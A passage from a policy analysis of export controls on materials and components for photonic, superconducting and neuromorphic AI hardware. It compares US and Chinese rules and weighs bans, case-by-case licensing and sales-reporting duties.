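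The rule has much less force over materials. Sumitomo Electric's indium phosphide, NanoLN's lithium niobate films and Brazilian niobium probably depend little on the kinds of American technology that the rule names. The United States would need Japan's help to control the indium phosphide and has no obvious legal way to control the lithium niobate films or the niobium.

### China's own machinery

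China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and detailed regulations on dual-use items followed in December 2024. The Ministry of Commerce can list goods that need a licence and foreign organisations that may not receive them. The 2026 licensing catalogue has about 70 more items than the 2025 edition, according to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026).

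China also tries to control what foreigners do with its goods. In February 2026 it barred exports of dual-use items to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. Companies in other countries are also forbidden to pass Chinese-made dual-use items to the first 20, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国出口管制快讯* (2026). American law can apply to a finished chip because it was made with American technology, but a rule based on Chinese origin may no longer apply once a Japanese factory has turned a Chinese wafer into a laser.

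A separate catalogue covers technology, such as designs and manufacturing know-how. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. They concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comment ran until 15 November, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration is also required if a foreign buyer takes control of the technology's owner.

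China's draft export controls would barely affect photonic and neuromorphic hardware, if at all. They would restrict exports of technology for designing AI chips that are stacked or sit side by side on a shared base, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Lightelligence's PACE puts a photonic chip and an electronic one in the same package, so a foreign company might need Chinese permission to license that design. Selling the finished processor would not require permission, because the draft doesn't cover products made with the listed technologies, as the ministry's spokesperson told CCTV News (2026). Sending a design abroad for manufacture would qualify for an automatic licence, Xinhua reports. The draft doesn't change China's existing export licence requirements for indium phosphide, gallium and germanium.

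### Who else buys these inputs?

The shares below are rough estimates of how much of the demand for each input comes from AI data centres, including their optical links and ordinary AI chips. Photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic computers probably account for less than 1% of demand for any input.

| Input | AI data centres' share | Other main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon photonics wafers from foundries | Over 80% | Telecoms, sensors |
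| Optical transceivers | 60–75% | Telecoms, ordinary cloud services |
| Indium phosphide substrates | 50–70% | Telecoms, sensors |
| Thin-film lithium niobate wafers | 10–30% | Long-distance telecoms, research |
| Silicon-on-insulator wafers | Under 10% | Phones, cars |
| Germanium | 3–7% | Optical fibre, infrared lenses, satellites |
| Gallium | Under 5% | Phones, LEDs, radar |
| Helium | 2–3% | MRI, laboratories, welding, other chips |
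| 4-kelvin coolers | Near zero | MRI, laboratories, quantum computing |
| Helium-3 | Near zero | Quantum computing, neutron detectors |
| Niobium | Near zero | Steel |

The helium estimate assumes that chip factories use 10 to 15% of world supply and that a fifth of that is used to make AI chips. The germanium estimate assumes that optical fibre takes a third of supply and that AI data centres buy 10 to 20% of that fibre. The table omits phone filters because they use solid lithium niobate crystal, and the table covers only thin films.

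A control on the first three inputs would affect AI, but mostly AI run on conventional GPU clusters. If a government withheld 4-kelvin coolers to stop superconducting computers, hospitals would be among the first affected.

### Ban, licence or report?

A ban is the easiest measure to explain to a customs officer. It suits finished processors better than materials, because processors have fewer innocent uses. China's gallium ban raised American factories' costs in 2025 but didn't reduce how much gallium they used.

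Case-by-case licensing can spare hospitals and telecoms companies only if reviewers can tell them apart from the intended targets. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 laser orders are for photonic processors. A reviewer who spots 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 90 orders for photonic processors and 999 others, or about 11 wrongly stopped orders for every correct one. Everyone else must still wait for approval. China's indium phosphide licensing caused shortages even though officials approved many licences.

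Requiring suppliers to report sales would do less damage than a control and would give governments information they now lack. A photonic foundry could, for example, report any customer that orders more than 1,000 processor wafers a year. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 wafers would supply about 20,000 processors like Lightmatter's, equal to some 1,300 H100s. A project matching 20,000 H100s would need 15,000 wafers, so it would be hard to miss if it used one foundry. Builders of large helium plants could report their few customers just as easily.

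Reporting doesn't stop a sale, and a buyer can split its orders or lie about their purpose. Foundries would also worry about revealing their customers' secrets. But a government that has collected reports for a few years can write a narrower licensing rule because it knows what normal orders look like. China's temporary registration scheme follows this sequence, with reports first and licences later.

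### Should governments act while the industries are small?

The case for acting early is that controls would burden few people. Only a handful of companies make photonic processors, and hardly anyone buys superconducting digital chips. Suppliers could still build reporting into their contracts and serial numbers into their laser modules. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, and that control has become expensive by the time they know.

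Small companies are also less able to absorb lost sales. Losing a few foreign customers could close SEEQC, a superconducting chip maker whose finances are already precarious. Foreign buyers may also avoid suppliers whose exports look uncertain. After the United States began treating commercial satellites as weapons in 1999, European manufacturers advertised satellites without the American parts that would bring them under those rules. In late 2012, Congress passed a law allowing looser rules, though people still dispute how much business American companies had lost under the strict ones. The 2024 controls on quantum refrigerators probably helped Chinese manufacturers in the same way, and Chinese software companies courted new customers within days of the 2025 software restriction.

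Controls on GPUs may already be pushing China towards photonics. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) describes a new photonic computing laboratory in Shanghai, whose director said that fundamental scientific problems still kept the chips from reaching their theoretical performance. Denying China foreign photonic parts now would give its laboratories another reason to develop local ones, years before anyone knows whether the processors will be useful.

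Entry 4A004 gives another reason to be wary of early controls. Governments acted early on optical and neural computers, but their definitions fit today's machines badly. A reporting duty based on wafers ordered or cooling power installed would stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on guessing which design will succeed. Stricter licensing could wait until a photonic or superconducting machine runs large AI models at a cost close to a GPU's, except for superconducting digital chips, which already require a licence.
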